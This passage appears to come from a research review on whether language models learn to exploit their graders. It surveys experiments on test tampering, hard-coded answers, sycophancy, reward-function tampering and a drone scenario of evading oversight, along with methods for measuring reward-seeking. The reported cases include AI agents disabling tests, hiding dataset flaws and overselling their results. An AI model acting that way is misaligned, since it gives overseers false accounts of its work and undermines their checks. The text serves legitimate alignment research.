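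The models also usually admitted the problem when Greenblatt asked directly. One AI built a dataset in which the questions revealed part of the answers, and presented a neat sample without mentioning this. When asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. A model with a drive to appear successful would probably have kept hiding the flaw, unless training had separately rewarded honest answers to direct questions.

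An AI company employee, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, attributed the faults to "learned heuristics" rather than strategy. Greenblatt agreed with much of the comment and replied that learned behaviours had turned out to be narrower and more context-dependent than expected in models this capable.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026, also takes a middle position, describing current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking, the wider family of motives that includes reward-seeking. It says models could also do sloppy work on hard-to-check tasks because they had too little feedback to learn to do it well, or because they are barely trying. An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing which parts of a task the model expects someone to check. A fitness-seeking model should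 improve those parts and neglect the rest, while a model that lacks the skill would do badly on both.

### Reflexes in some settings, pursuit in others

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a similar test in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026). A "reward-instilled reflex" stays the same when the model receives evidence that the behaviour no longer works, while "flexible reward-pursuit" changes with the evidence. nostalgebraist classes the faults in Greenblatt's list as reflexes. Opus is easily convinced that a user dislikes overselling, but getting it to stop is almost impossible. This shows that Opus is not simply trying to satisfy that user. It is weaker evidence that Opus is not trying to please a grader, because a model could believe the user and still expect a grader to reward the old behaviour.

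A model can also cheat often in one setting and rarely in another. The evaluation organisation METR could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score because it cheated so often, yet nostalgebraist used it almost daily for programming and could not recall it cheating. The proposed explanation is that models pursue reward flexibly when a task looks as if it will be graded, and otherwise behave much as users intend, apart from a few leftover habits. If so, a model could have a general tendency to exploit grading that its users rarely see.

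Readers suggested that how long a model works unsupervised might matter more than whether the task looks graded. One reader described leaving a coding agent to work until several hundred tests passed, and returning to find that it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the answers to ten others. METR's tests and Greenblatt's projects both involved long periods of work without human guidance, whereas nostalgebraist's typical use was conversational. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the amount of supervision while keeping the signs of grading the same, and then doing the reverse.

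### Which faults come to light

These cases overrepresent feedback errors that are easy to notice. A strange word is easy to spot and count, and OpenAI could trace the goblins by searching its training answers for them. A general tendency to please has no such marker, and it can improve the measurements that developers use to look for problems. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the users who tried it in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. If the flattery had been milder, OpenAI might never have withdrawn the update.

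Overselling can be even harder to detect, because it misleads the people and models that review the work. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted an exaggerated report even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Suppose a company's models have ten quirks and ten tendencies to please the grader, and investigators find eight of the quirks but only one of the tendencies. Judging by the public record, quirks would then seem eight times as common.

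Greenblatt's own sample is probably biased the other way, because unusually hard, unsupervised projects bring out more misbehaviour than ordinary use. Commercial pressure may widen the gap between the faults people see and the faults that remain. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that these faults would be greatly reduced on comparable projects within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

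## Does an exploit learned on one flaw carry over to others?

Released models train under many graders at once, so their faults can't show whether learning one exploit led to another. To find out, researchers run controlled experiments in which they train a model on one set of flawed graders, test it on a different set, and compare it with a model that never trained on the flaws.

If the trained model exploits the new graders more often, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have learned a surface trick, such as returning a fixed value, that happens to work on both the old and new graders. It may have picked up a general habit of cutting corners, doing the least work that looks finished. Or it may be seeking reward by acting on its beliefs about the grader.

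Suppose the coding assistant has learned only to hard-code answers to visible tests. The three explanations predict different behaviour in new situations:

| New situation | Surface trick | Cutting corners | Beliefs about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different problems with visible tests | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Hard-codes |
| Rubric credits claims of checking | Runs the checks | Claims checks it never ran | Claims checks it never ran |
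| Scanner skips "third-party" files, but relabelling takes extra work | Labels files truthfully | Labels files truthfully | Mislabels files |
| Visible tests, plus hidden tests the model knows about | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Writes a general solution |

Only the last two situations distinguish beliefs about the grader from a habit of cutting corners, and few experiments have included anything like them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by changing what a model believes about its grader.

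### Early evidence from 2024

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, built eight sets of multiple-choice questions whose scoring favoured a false or unethical answer. They trained a model on four sets, which rewarded exploits such as agreeing with a user's opinion or choosing whichever answer the grader had said would earn the most points. They used the other four to test for different exploits, such as choosing code written only to pass a faulty test or, as an email assistant, hiding a complaint about its own conduct.

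The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for 15 rounds, each time on the highest-scoring of the five answers it wrote to each question. By the end it exploited the test questions 2.6 times as often as before, although the rise ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 points for the faulty code test. Its written reasoning also referred more often to the user's beliefs and to how the grader would judge the answer. This fits the third explanation, but every training set involved a grader or a user with an opinion, so the model may only have learned to write about them.

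That run had no comparison model trained on questions without a flaw. A second experiment had a better control: one copy of the model was trained to imitate GPT-4 answers written to win approval, and another to imitate helpful and honest GPT-4 answers. Training on the approval-seeking answers led to 1.3 to 2 times as much exploitation of unfamiliar questions as the best baseline, depending on the set-up. But training on the helpful answers also increased exploitation in most set-ups, possibly because almost any further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Part of the 2.6-fold rise may have the same cause.

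The researchers also trained a copy on 500 answers that agreed with the user. It scored higher on every set of questions except the code choice and the email assistant, the two they considered least similar to flattery. A rule such as "choose what the person in the question would like" could explain the transfer and its limits, even if the copy had no general disposition to exploit graders.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a longer chain of exploits in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train an assistant on increasingly gameable tasks, from flattery to a chance to edit its own reward function. According to Wang and colleagues, success at the early tasks made later exploits more likely, and in rare cases the assistant tampered with its reward without any training on that task. Retraining it not to exploit the early tasks made tampering less common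 but did not eliminate it.

The reduction suggests that the early exploits and the tampering had something in common. The tampering that remained could have come from a separate habit, or from a general disposition that retraining had suppressed only on familiar tasks. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that models including GPT-4o and o1-preview could find exploits of this kind by repeatedly reflecting on their own attempts, without such a curriculum or any other additional training. The curriculum may therefore have made the assistant more willing to use exploits it could already work out.

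### From one coding exploit to another

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether one coding exploit carries over to another. Their training task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. They first trained small models to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 190 of which involved cheating. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded any solution that passed, honest or not.

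Next they tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and measured how often the models cheated in solutions that passed the visible tests. The rate rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and it reached 17 percent for Qwen3-8B. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, the three models cheated in 10 to 14 percent of passing solutions.

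Because the measure leaves out failed solutions, it would also rise if a model became worse at honest programming. That can't explain much of the increase, though. To move from 3 to 38 percent without cheating more often, a model would have to pass honestly only about a twentieth as often as before.

The exploit also changed with the task. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, whereas on HumanEval the models hard-coded answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a particular technique.

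One example suggests a narrower explanation. The task was to find the largest number below *n* that divides *n*, and the expected answer in both visible tests was 1. The model returned 1 for every input, with a comment saying that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. On the puzzles, it had overridden the test to return True every time. A simple trick, overriding something and returning a constant, could explain both cases. The two tasks also used the same two-file format, and the prompts stated that the model would earn a reward only if the test passed. But another model wrote out the expected sums for two particular lists, which is harder to explain as the same trick.

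The most useful control comes from runs that penalised cheating during reinforcement learning. With the same starting model and imitation data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 percent as the penalty increased. Most of the transfer therefore depended on rewarding the exploit, not on practice with the puzzles alone. The researchers also removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage. This kept cheating near zero on the puzzles, the only tasks for which they report this control. None of their controls distinguishes cutting corners from acting on beliefs about the grader, because a hard-coded answer is both less work and more likely to pass.

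A model can also learn to find unfamiliar exploits without becoming much more inclined to use them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, describes a set of programming problems with 26 types of grading flaw. The researchers trained models to imitate 371 examples of exploits for 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each used about 35 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25 percent, but Qwen used less than 5 percent.

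Each problem in this collection contains a hint about its flaw, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message. GPT-OSS might therefore have learned to act on odd details in a problem description, a surface trick that works for all 26 types.

In a later experiment, EleutherAI tracked GPT-OSS-20b through similar training. The share of attempts in which it exploited unfamiliar flaws rose from about 0.03 percent to 61 percent. Two control models, one trained on ordinary benchmark problems and the other on misaligned answers, stayed below 10 percent. But the controls' training material looked quite different from the test problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exploits.

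The model's reasoning changed during this training. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning for 35 of 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, this was true of only 32 of 192. EleutherAI's researchers describe the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as deliberate. The best explanation of transfer may therefore change as training continues, even for a single model.

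### From code to conversation

Transfer between coding and conversation is harder to attribute to a shared trick. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit one kind of reward error and tested them on others. They counted a model as gaming code if it hard-coded outputs or manipulated the tests, and as sycophantic if it abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The baseline rates match those they report for Llama-2-7B, the oldest of their three models.

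| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | With ordinary training on the tested flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code gaming | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 61.3% |

The two increases are similar in percentage points but differ more as shares of the increase from direct training. Training on code gaming raised sycophancy by about 62 percent as much as direct training on sycophancy did, while training on sycophancy raised code gaming by about 42 percent as much as direct training on code gaming did. Beigi and colleagues likewise found that code gaming spread to other areas more strongly than sycophancy or overlong answers did.

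The researchers also trained classifiers to detect exploits from patterns inside the reward model. A classifier trained on sycophancy could recognise overlong answers fairly well, and vice versa. Classifiers transferred much less well between code gaming and either of the others, scoring 0.55 to 0.62, where chance is 0.5. The behaviour spread between areas even though the exploits produced quite different patterns inside the reward model, which counts against the idea that they share a simple trick.

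Unlike in ordinary training, the model also earned a bonus for getting exploits past the classifier, which directly encouraged it to search for exploits that would escape detection. This may have produced broader transfer than an accidental flaw would.

The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, and the researchers report no comparison with a model trained for the same amount on tasks without flaws. Such a model might also abandon correct answers more readily, if coding practice had weakened the effects of its earlier training in conversation. That weakening would explain the rise in code gaming less well, because losing programming skill does not by itself lead a model to hard-code answers.

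*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides some evidence that corner-cutting is not a complete explanation. GPT-4.1 was trained to imitate high-scoring answers to about 750 tasks in which any exploit did only minor harm. Its rate of exploiting tasks where this would do serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. The exploiting also carried over to tasks in which the model had to evade oversight.

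In one task, a fire-service drone earns a point for every hotspot it films in a warehouse. It can score more by starting fires with its own torch, then avoid a penalty by deleting the torch from its flight log. This exploit isn't a way of cutting corners, because it takes more steps than flying the planned route and requires an understanding of how the reward works.

However, each prompt describes how the grader calculates the reward, and all the tasks have a similar structure. A model could learn a procedure for this type of prompt, such as finding the command that raises the stated score, without learning anything about graders in other settings. Some versions of the tasks had no successful exploit, to distinguish a model that exploits flaws from one that misbehaves regardless. This control is weak because human reviewers found that only 16 of 25 such versions worked as intended. The smaller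 GPT-4.1-mini showed less transfer.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate low-stakes exploits on a wider range of tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. Wang and colleagues report that the models then exploited new environments. Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of the demonstrations in that training data were deliberate hacks, whereas ordinary training data might contain only a few. The experiment therefore shows that exploits can carry over when the training data has a high concentration of hacks, but not how often flawed feedback would produce such a concentration.

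### Uneven transfer

Transfer can depend heavily on where the training exploits come from. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a model learned to find loopholes in historical systems of rules. Its best saved version then found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in two invented sets of rules than models trained directly on those sets did. The historical rules contained several interacting loopholes, which may have taught the model a more general way to search for them. However, this is evidence about skill, and EleutherAI's Qwen model shows that a model can have the skill but seldom use it unprompted.

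In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing models on text games with four planted exploits. A model could read a hidden solution, use a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions or insert text into them. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug in 8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of any model, but inserted text into its opponent's instructions in 31 percent, the highest rate. Seven of the 12 models never inserted any text.

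If models differed in their general willingness to exploit flaws, those that used one exploit often should also use the others often. Across the 12 models, the correlation between reading hidden solutions and using bugs is about 0.01. The correlation between reading an opponent's instructions and altering them is about 0.4, or about 0.7 without Gemini, so closely related exploits may go together. These figures come from few runs, and a model that never opened the right folder couldn't use the exploit, even if it was willing to. The models' training histories are also unknown, so the experiment can't show what any of them learned from a particular flaw.

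### Imitated exploits and discovered ones

Many of these experiments gave the model exploits to copy, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to discover them first.

Models have been much less reliable at discovering exploits on their own. When Khalifa and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to exploit the puzzles. EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts at a solution that contained errors but passed weak tests.

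The examples a model copies also influence which exploit it uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered with tests after seeing o4-mini do so. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and altered the puzzle. In one case, it failed to reach the target of 57, wrongly claimed that 175 was the closest it could get, and changed the target to 175.

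Models given examples to copy did not always start exploiting. Gupta and Joshi report that only two of the six models that had not exploited by themselves, both Qwen models, began within 100 steps of reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. The other four exploited the puzzles rarely or never. One of these, Llama-3.2-3B, cheated about 80 percent of the time after Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheating examples from about 1 percent to between 5 and 20 percent of a smaller dataset.

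Reinforcement learning can also spread an exploit learned by imitation to other tasks. After imitation alone, Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3 percent of its passing HumanEval solutions, and the rate rose to 17 percent after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. None of these studies trained one copy of a model by imitation and another by discovery until both exploited equally often, then compared them on the same unfamiliar flaws. A June 2026 experiment came closest to testing discovery across many exploits. GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned varied coding exploits by reinforcement learning alone, and both then exploited some unfamiliar tasks but missed obvious openings in others.

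## How can we tell whether a model is tracking its grader?

Few of the transfer experiments could distinguish a model that acts on beliefs about its grader from one that exploits flaws out of habit. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. The imaginary coding assistant might write the same general solution because its users want one, because it usually writes one, or because it expects hidden tests.

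A model's written reasoning is only sometimes enough to tell whether it is tracking its grader. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and Højmark and colleagues note that reasoning about a grader often does not correspond clearly to what the model then does. The more direct test is to change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same.

### Teaching a model its grader's biases

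Marks, Treutlein and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They wanted to give a model a secret objective so that teams of investigators could practise finding it. They first trained a Claude model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score chatbots, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of the biases, and it went on to exploit the held-out ones too.

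Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents, trained on 46 biases and again held out five. They later used one further bias, against any admission that flawed training affects a model's behaviour, to teach the model to hide its objective. For each prompt, the model wrote six answers, and each answer's reward was the number of biases it exploited. Direct preference optimisation then made the two answers with the highest rewards more likely relative to the two with the lowest.

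After this training, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often. Learning 46 separate habits would not explain the increase on the held-out biases, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not lead a model to add a film recommendation or an unnecessary decimal place.

A second version of the model only imitated the high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones. It exploited the trained biases more often than before, but the held-out ones less often. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter let through some answers that could have exploited a held-out bias but did not. Imitating these answers would teach the model not to exploit held-out biases. Comparing answers would not teach this, because the low-scoring answer usually did not exploit the held-out bias either, and the two differed mainly in whether they exploited the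 other biases. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning might also favour the more general lesson, since it too compares answers.

The main limit of both experiments is that the researchers gave the model the list of biases. The models only had to recall and apply it, and "do whatever was on the list" is a much narrower rule than "work out what the grader wants". The replication also encouraged reward-seeking, because the model wrote four of the six answers to each prompt under instructions to maximise its reward-model score. It wrote these answers with a private plan, which the researchers removed before training.

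In a further test that did go beyond the list, the researchers showed each model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer, and then asked about an unrelated article. During training, the Claude model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. Llama's grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. This is some evidence that the Claude model had learned to follow reward models in general, but there is little evidence that Llama had.

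Sheshadri and colleagues also analyzed Llama's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate components. One component became active both when the model exploited several quite different biases and when it read the documents describing them, which suggests a shared mechanism. But the same component responded to chemistry and other technical writing in the original model, and the researchers don't report switching it off to see whether the exploits stopped.

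### Why not put the belief in the prompt?

The news-article test relied on what the model read in its prompt. Such a test is easy to run, but a capable model may realise that someone is testing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a model that read about a conflict between its users and its grader, and reasoned that it should side with the users because the real graders would reward that. It gave the same answer as a model with the intended goal would, but did so to please a grader.

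Prompt tests can show whom a model is trying to please when that aim is obvious. The researchers instructed models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership above all else, then stated what each party liked and checked whose preference the models followed. The test identified the right party every time. Without such an instruction, models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt explicitly asked them to think about each party.

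The result also depended on which message described the conflict. GPT-5.5 clearly favoured the grader when it was the developer's message, but only weakly when it was the user's. Because the measurement changes this much with the layout of the prompt, it is a poor way to compare two models.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Højmark and colleagues instead use synthetic document finetuning, which changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents that treat a claim as true. Their claims concern three choices of Python style:

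- building a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension, or with a for-loop
- using single or double quotation marks
- catching errors as they arise, or letting the program stop

Neither option in each pair makes the code more correct, so a model has little reason to switch unless it cares who prefers what.

The grader in the documents is an automatic OpenAI system that scores code during reinforcement learning. Other documents describe what developers who use AI coding tools prefer, what OpenAI's leadership prefers, and what an invented European Union law on code clarity requires. The researchers included the law as an authority that should have little influence on models. For each combination of authority and preference, they generated about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos, news stories and academic papers.

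The documents describe what each authority prefers. They leave out how AI models respond, because a model could simply copy any response they described. By contrast, Anthropic has used documents about a fictional Claude that is driven to maximise reward. A model that exploited graders after reading those might be imitating the character rather than acting on its own beliefs about what the grader prefers.

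Suppose the coding assistant reads only that its grader likes list comprehensions, and starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that its users would like them too, or it may use them more just because it has read about them so often. Early versions of the experiment had this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted them. Its code changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not identify which one it was trying to please.

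The solution is to make the grader's preferences conflict with users' preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies read about both styles, so any effect of familiarity should be equal and cancel out when the copies are compared. If a copy adopts the grader's style, it also can't be because it thinks users prefer that style too.

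*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the measure as

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a style, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is the alternative. G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the first copy of the model uses f after learning that G prefers f and D prefers ¬f. R(G_¬f, D_f) is the same rate for the second copy, which learned the reverse. The logit of a rate R is its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference more than the opposing authority's.

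Suppose each copy of the assistant writes 98 programs. The first copy uses comprehensions in 79 and the second in 29. The researchers estimate each rate as (uses + 1) / (programs + 2), which keeps it away from exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds would be infinite. The rates are therefore 0.80 and 0.30, and

Δ = ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.30 / 0.70) = 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.23

In other words, the odds of a comprehension are about nine times as high when the grader is the one that prefers it. With the same rates, three kinds of model would look like this:

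| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +2.23 |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −2.23 |
| Follows neither | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Log-odds matter because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. If the two rates were 99 and 90 percent, they would differ by only 9 percentage points, but their log-odds would differ by 2.40, slightly more than in the example.

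A gap of zero is hard to interpret. It could mean that neither authority influences the model, or that both influence it equally. The model may also have learned the claims but fail to retrieve them when it writes code. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they acknowledge that a zero result on a new model could mean only that the recipe doesn't suit that model.

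### Checking the method on models with a known favourite

To test whether the gap identifies the right authority, the researchers built three versions of gpt-oss-120b that aimed to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. They put the model in workspaces where pleasing each of the three required different behavior, and told it which one to serve. They kept the attempts in which it followed that instruction, rewrote its reasoning to present serving that party as its own goal, and trained the model on these edited attempts with the instruction removed. None of this training involved the three Python styles.

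Before any work with synthetic documents, the researchers asked each version whom it tried to please. The grader-pleasing version named the grader 99 percent of the time, the leadership-pleasing version named the leadership 94 percent, and the user-pleasing version named users 82 percent. In new workspaces, each version acted for its intended authority in roughly 70 percent of attempts.

On short Python tasks, the contrastive test identified the right authority for all three. For example, when the researchers set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing version's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies. The results for quotation marks and error handling were in the same direction.

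The user-pleasing version did worse on the other three evaluations, which involved longer programming exercises, a moral dilemma and a promise to a supervisor. The gap leaned slightly towards the grader in these evaluations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to the version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and tended to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, so training had to overcome both tendencies. During development, more varied training data also reduced the lean towards the grader.

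This explanation is plausible, partly because the user-pleasing version had moved towards users on all four evaluations compared with the original model. But it means that the sign of the gap alone does not reliably show whether a model mainly favours its grader or its users. Someone who didn't know how this version had been trained would have concluded from three of the four evaluations that it slightly preferred its grader. Comparing the same model before and after some training is safer, because a difference in how believable the grader's and users' documents are would affect both measurements and so should not by itself produce a change between them.

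The validation also involved fairly shallow preferences. The researchers trained in these preferences with roughly 7,000 examples per version and caution that such training probably teaches surface patterns more than deep goals. A model that developed a motive over a long run of reinforcement learning might respond differently to the documents.

### Two models that had learned to exploit tests

The researchers then tried the method on two models they had not built. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on coding tasks where unit tests determined the reward. Both learned to get past the tests by changing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the unmodified originals the same documents about Python style, and compared the gaps.

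The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the two copies used comprehensions on the short Python tasks. Positive figures are in the grader's favour.

| Model | Setting | Before exploit training | After exploit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Grader against users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average over three opposing authorities | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Grader against users | 0 | 7 |
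| Kimi K2.5 | Average over three opposing authorities | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned test files or any other exploit the models had learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* therefore infers that the models had developed a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not only narrow tricks.

For gpt-oss-120b, this is strong evidence against the simplest version of the local-quirk view. A habit of editing test files doesn't explain why the model would change how it builds a list. Neither does a habit of cutting corners, because comprehensions take the same effort whoever is said to prefer them. The difference between the two copies was their beliefs about who wanted what, and those beliefs affected the code much more after the exploit training.

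"Broad" is harder to justify, because the exploit training and every test of the result used coding tasks. The gap also grew on most of the three longer coding evaluations, but nobody checked whether these models had become more inclined to please a grader in medical advice or ordinary conversation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* treats reward-seeking as something a model can show on one kind of task and not on another.

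Following a grader's taste in code is also much less serious than exploiting its mistakes. The measure shows that a model responds to what it has learned about the grader, but not how hard it would try to learn more. As described earlier, versions of the same two models that learned exploits in a similar way missed obvious chances to use them on some unfamiliar tasks. A model that readily follows a preference it knows about could still rarely search for flaws in the grader.

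### Why did Kimi change so little?

Kimi's smaller change may mean that it had become less of a reward-seeker than gpt-oss-120b. Redwood Research already had that impression, reporting that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. This agreement gives the measure some support.

But the method may also suit Kimi less well. The documents described OpenAI's grader and OpenAI's leadership, and Kimi has no obvious reason to treat either as its own. The researchers had also chosen the main training settings in earlier work on gpt-oss models. On the task with the promise to a supervisor, Kimi almost never wrote code that catches errors, whichever authority was supposed to want it. In the runs about error handling, only about 1 percent of its reasoning mentioned what the documents had taught it. If Kimi didn't recall the preferences, these runs can't show whether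 it would follow them.

Chance may account for part of Kimi's change too. The researchers normally trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller gpt-oss model, the final rates ranged from 82 to 86 percent. The five runs shared most of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more. Variation of this size could account for much of Kimi's 7-point rise against users, though not for gpt-oss-120b's 53-point rise. The average over the three opposing authorities is somewhat better evidence that Kimi changed at all.

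### What else did the documents change?

The method works only if the documents change a model's beliefs without changing its motives. The researchers did not compare the models on a wide range of unrelated prompts before and after training on the documents, and some of their other checks suggest that the documents changed more than beliefs.

Before training on the documents, the three versions with known favourites acted for their chosen authority in about 70 percent of attempts in the workspaces. Afterwards, they did so in only 37 to 46 percent. The documents had weakened the preference, but the method could still detect it, because each version still favoured its chosen authority over the other two.

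The two models from Redwood Research also kept some of their tendency to exploit tests. The researchers gave them a coding task that included one impossible test. After training on the documents, the gpt-oss-120b exploiter passed the impossible test in 39 percent of attempts, mostly by writing a special case into its solution. The original model, trained on the same documents, passed it in 16 percent. The exploiter had learned to edit test files, but it did so in only 2 percent of attempts, no more often than the original. The Kimi exploiter still edited the file in 13 percent of attempts, while the original Kimi never did.

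Nor did the models remember both sides of each conflict equally well. In one setting, the gpt-oss-120b exploiter correctly recalled what users preferred 71 percent of the time, while its recall of the grader's preferences averaged 98 percent across settings. When the researchers trained it on the documents about users alone, its recall of their preference rose to 99 percent. So it could learn the fact, but it lost track of it when the grader wanted the opposite. (About a quarter of the answers in that check didn't count, because the model gave no usable answer. It often went looking for one in places that didn't exist, such as a code repository.)

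The researchers regard this uneven memory as another sign of which authority a model prioritizes. They may be right, but the uneven memory also makes the 86-point gap harder to interpret. A copy that recalls both preferences and follows the grader's is overriding its users, whereas one that recalls only the grader's preference faces no conflict and may simply be using what it remembers. Counting only the attempts in which the model correctly recalled both preferences would help separate these cases, though it would leave fewer attempts to count.

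Open disbelief seems to have been rare. Automated graders scanned about 26,000 of the exploiting models' responses for suspicion that the claims were planted. The researchers read the responses that a stronger grader still flagged and found one that raised the possibility that the information about the grader might be a "red herring". The scan would have missed any doubt not expressed in the responses.

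The comparison also lacks an important control, a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with sound tests. Without it, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the exploits from the effect of training under a grader. This matters because the same method detected growing attention to the grader during an OpenAI run meant to improve problem-solving rather than teach exploits. If sound tests raised the gap as much as flawed ones, fixing reward errors would not be enough to prevent reward-seeking.

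## Do larger models and more reasoning training make models track their graders?

A new model is usually larger than the one it replaces, has had more capabilities RL (reinforcement learning aimed at solving tasks, as opposed to safety training), and encodes more information about how companies train and test models. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show which of these differences makes a model track its grader.

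Model size and the amount of reasoning training could both plausibly affect whether a model tracks its grader. More RL gives a model more chances to earn reward by thinking about its grader. Knowledge of the training process makes those thoughts more accurate, and this knowledge can grow without any RL, because newer models are trained on more recent writing about graders and reward hacking. Larger models might be better at learning general strategies, such as tracking the grader. But they could also track it less, because they can complete more tasks honestly and so have less to gain from exploits.

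### The o3 training run

Researchers can hold model size fixed by comparing checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* does this for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers took four checkpoints from the capabilities RL that came before o3's safety training. They made 36 copies of each, one for every combination of three Python style choices, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs.

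Each copy then wrote code in 14 evaluations. Ten involved an ethical problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code. The average gap grew in the grader's favour between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other.

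That contrast helps rule out the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better. Better absorption should also have widened the gaps between the other authorities, at least where the model already preferred one of them to another. The researchers also considered whether longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, but concluded that this didn't adequately explain the rise.

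The effect was strong on short Python tasks and on the task with a promise to a supervisor, but weaker and more mixed on the moral dilemma and the longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The model may have recalled the documents less often in those settings, or been less inclined to please the grader. All of this evidence comes from one training run of one model.

### A promise to a supervisor

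The researchers then used the same method on a choice with higher stakes than quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. One copy had read that the grader rewards completion no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the gap in log-odds calculated from these rates.

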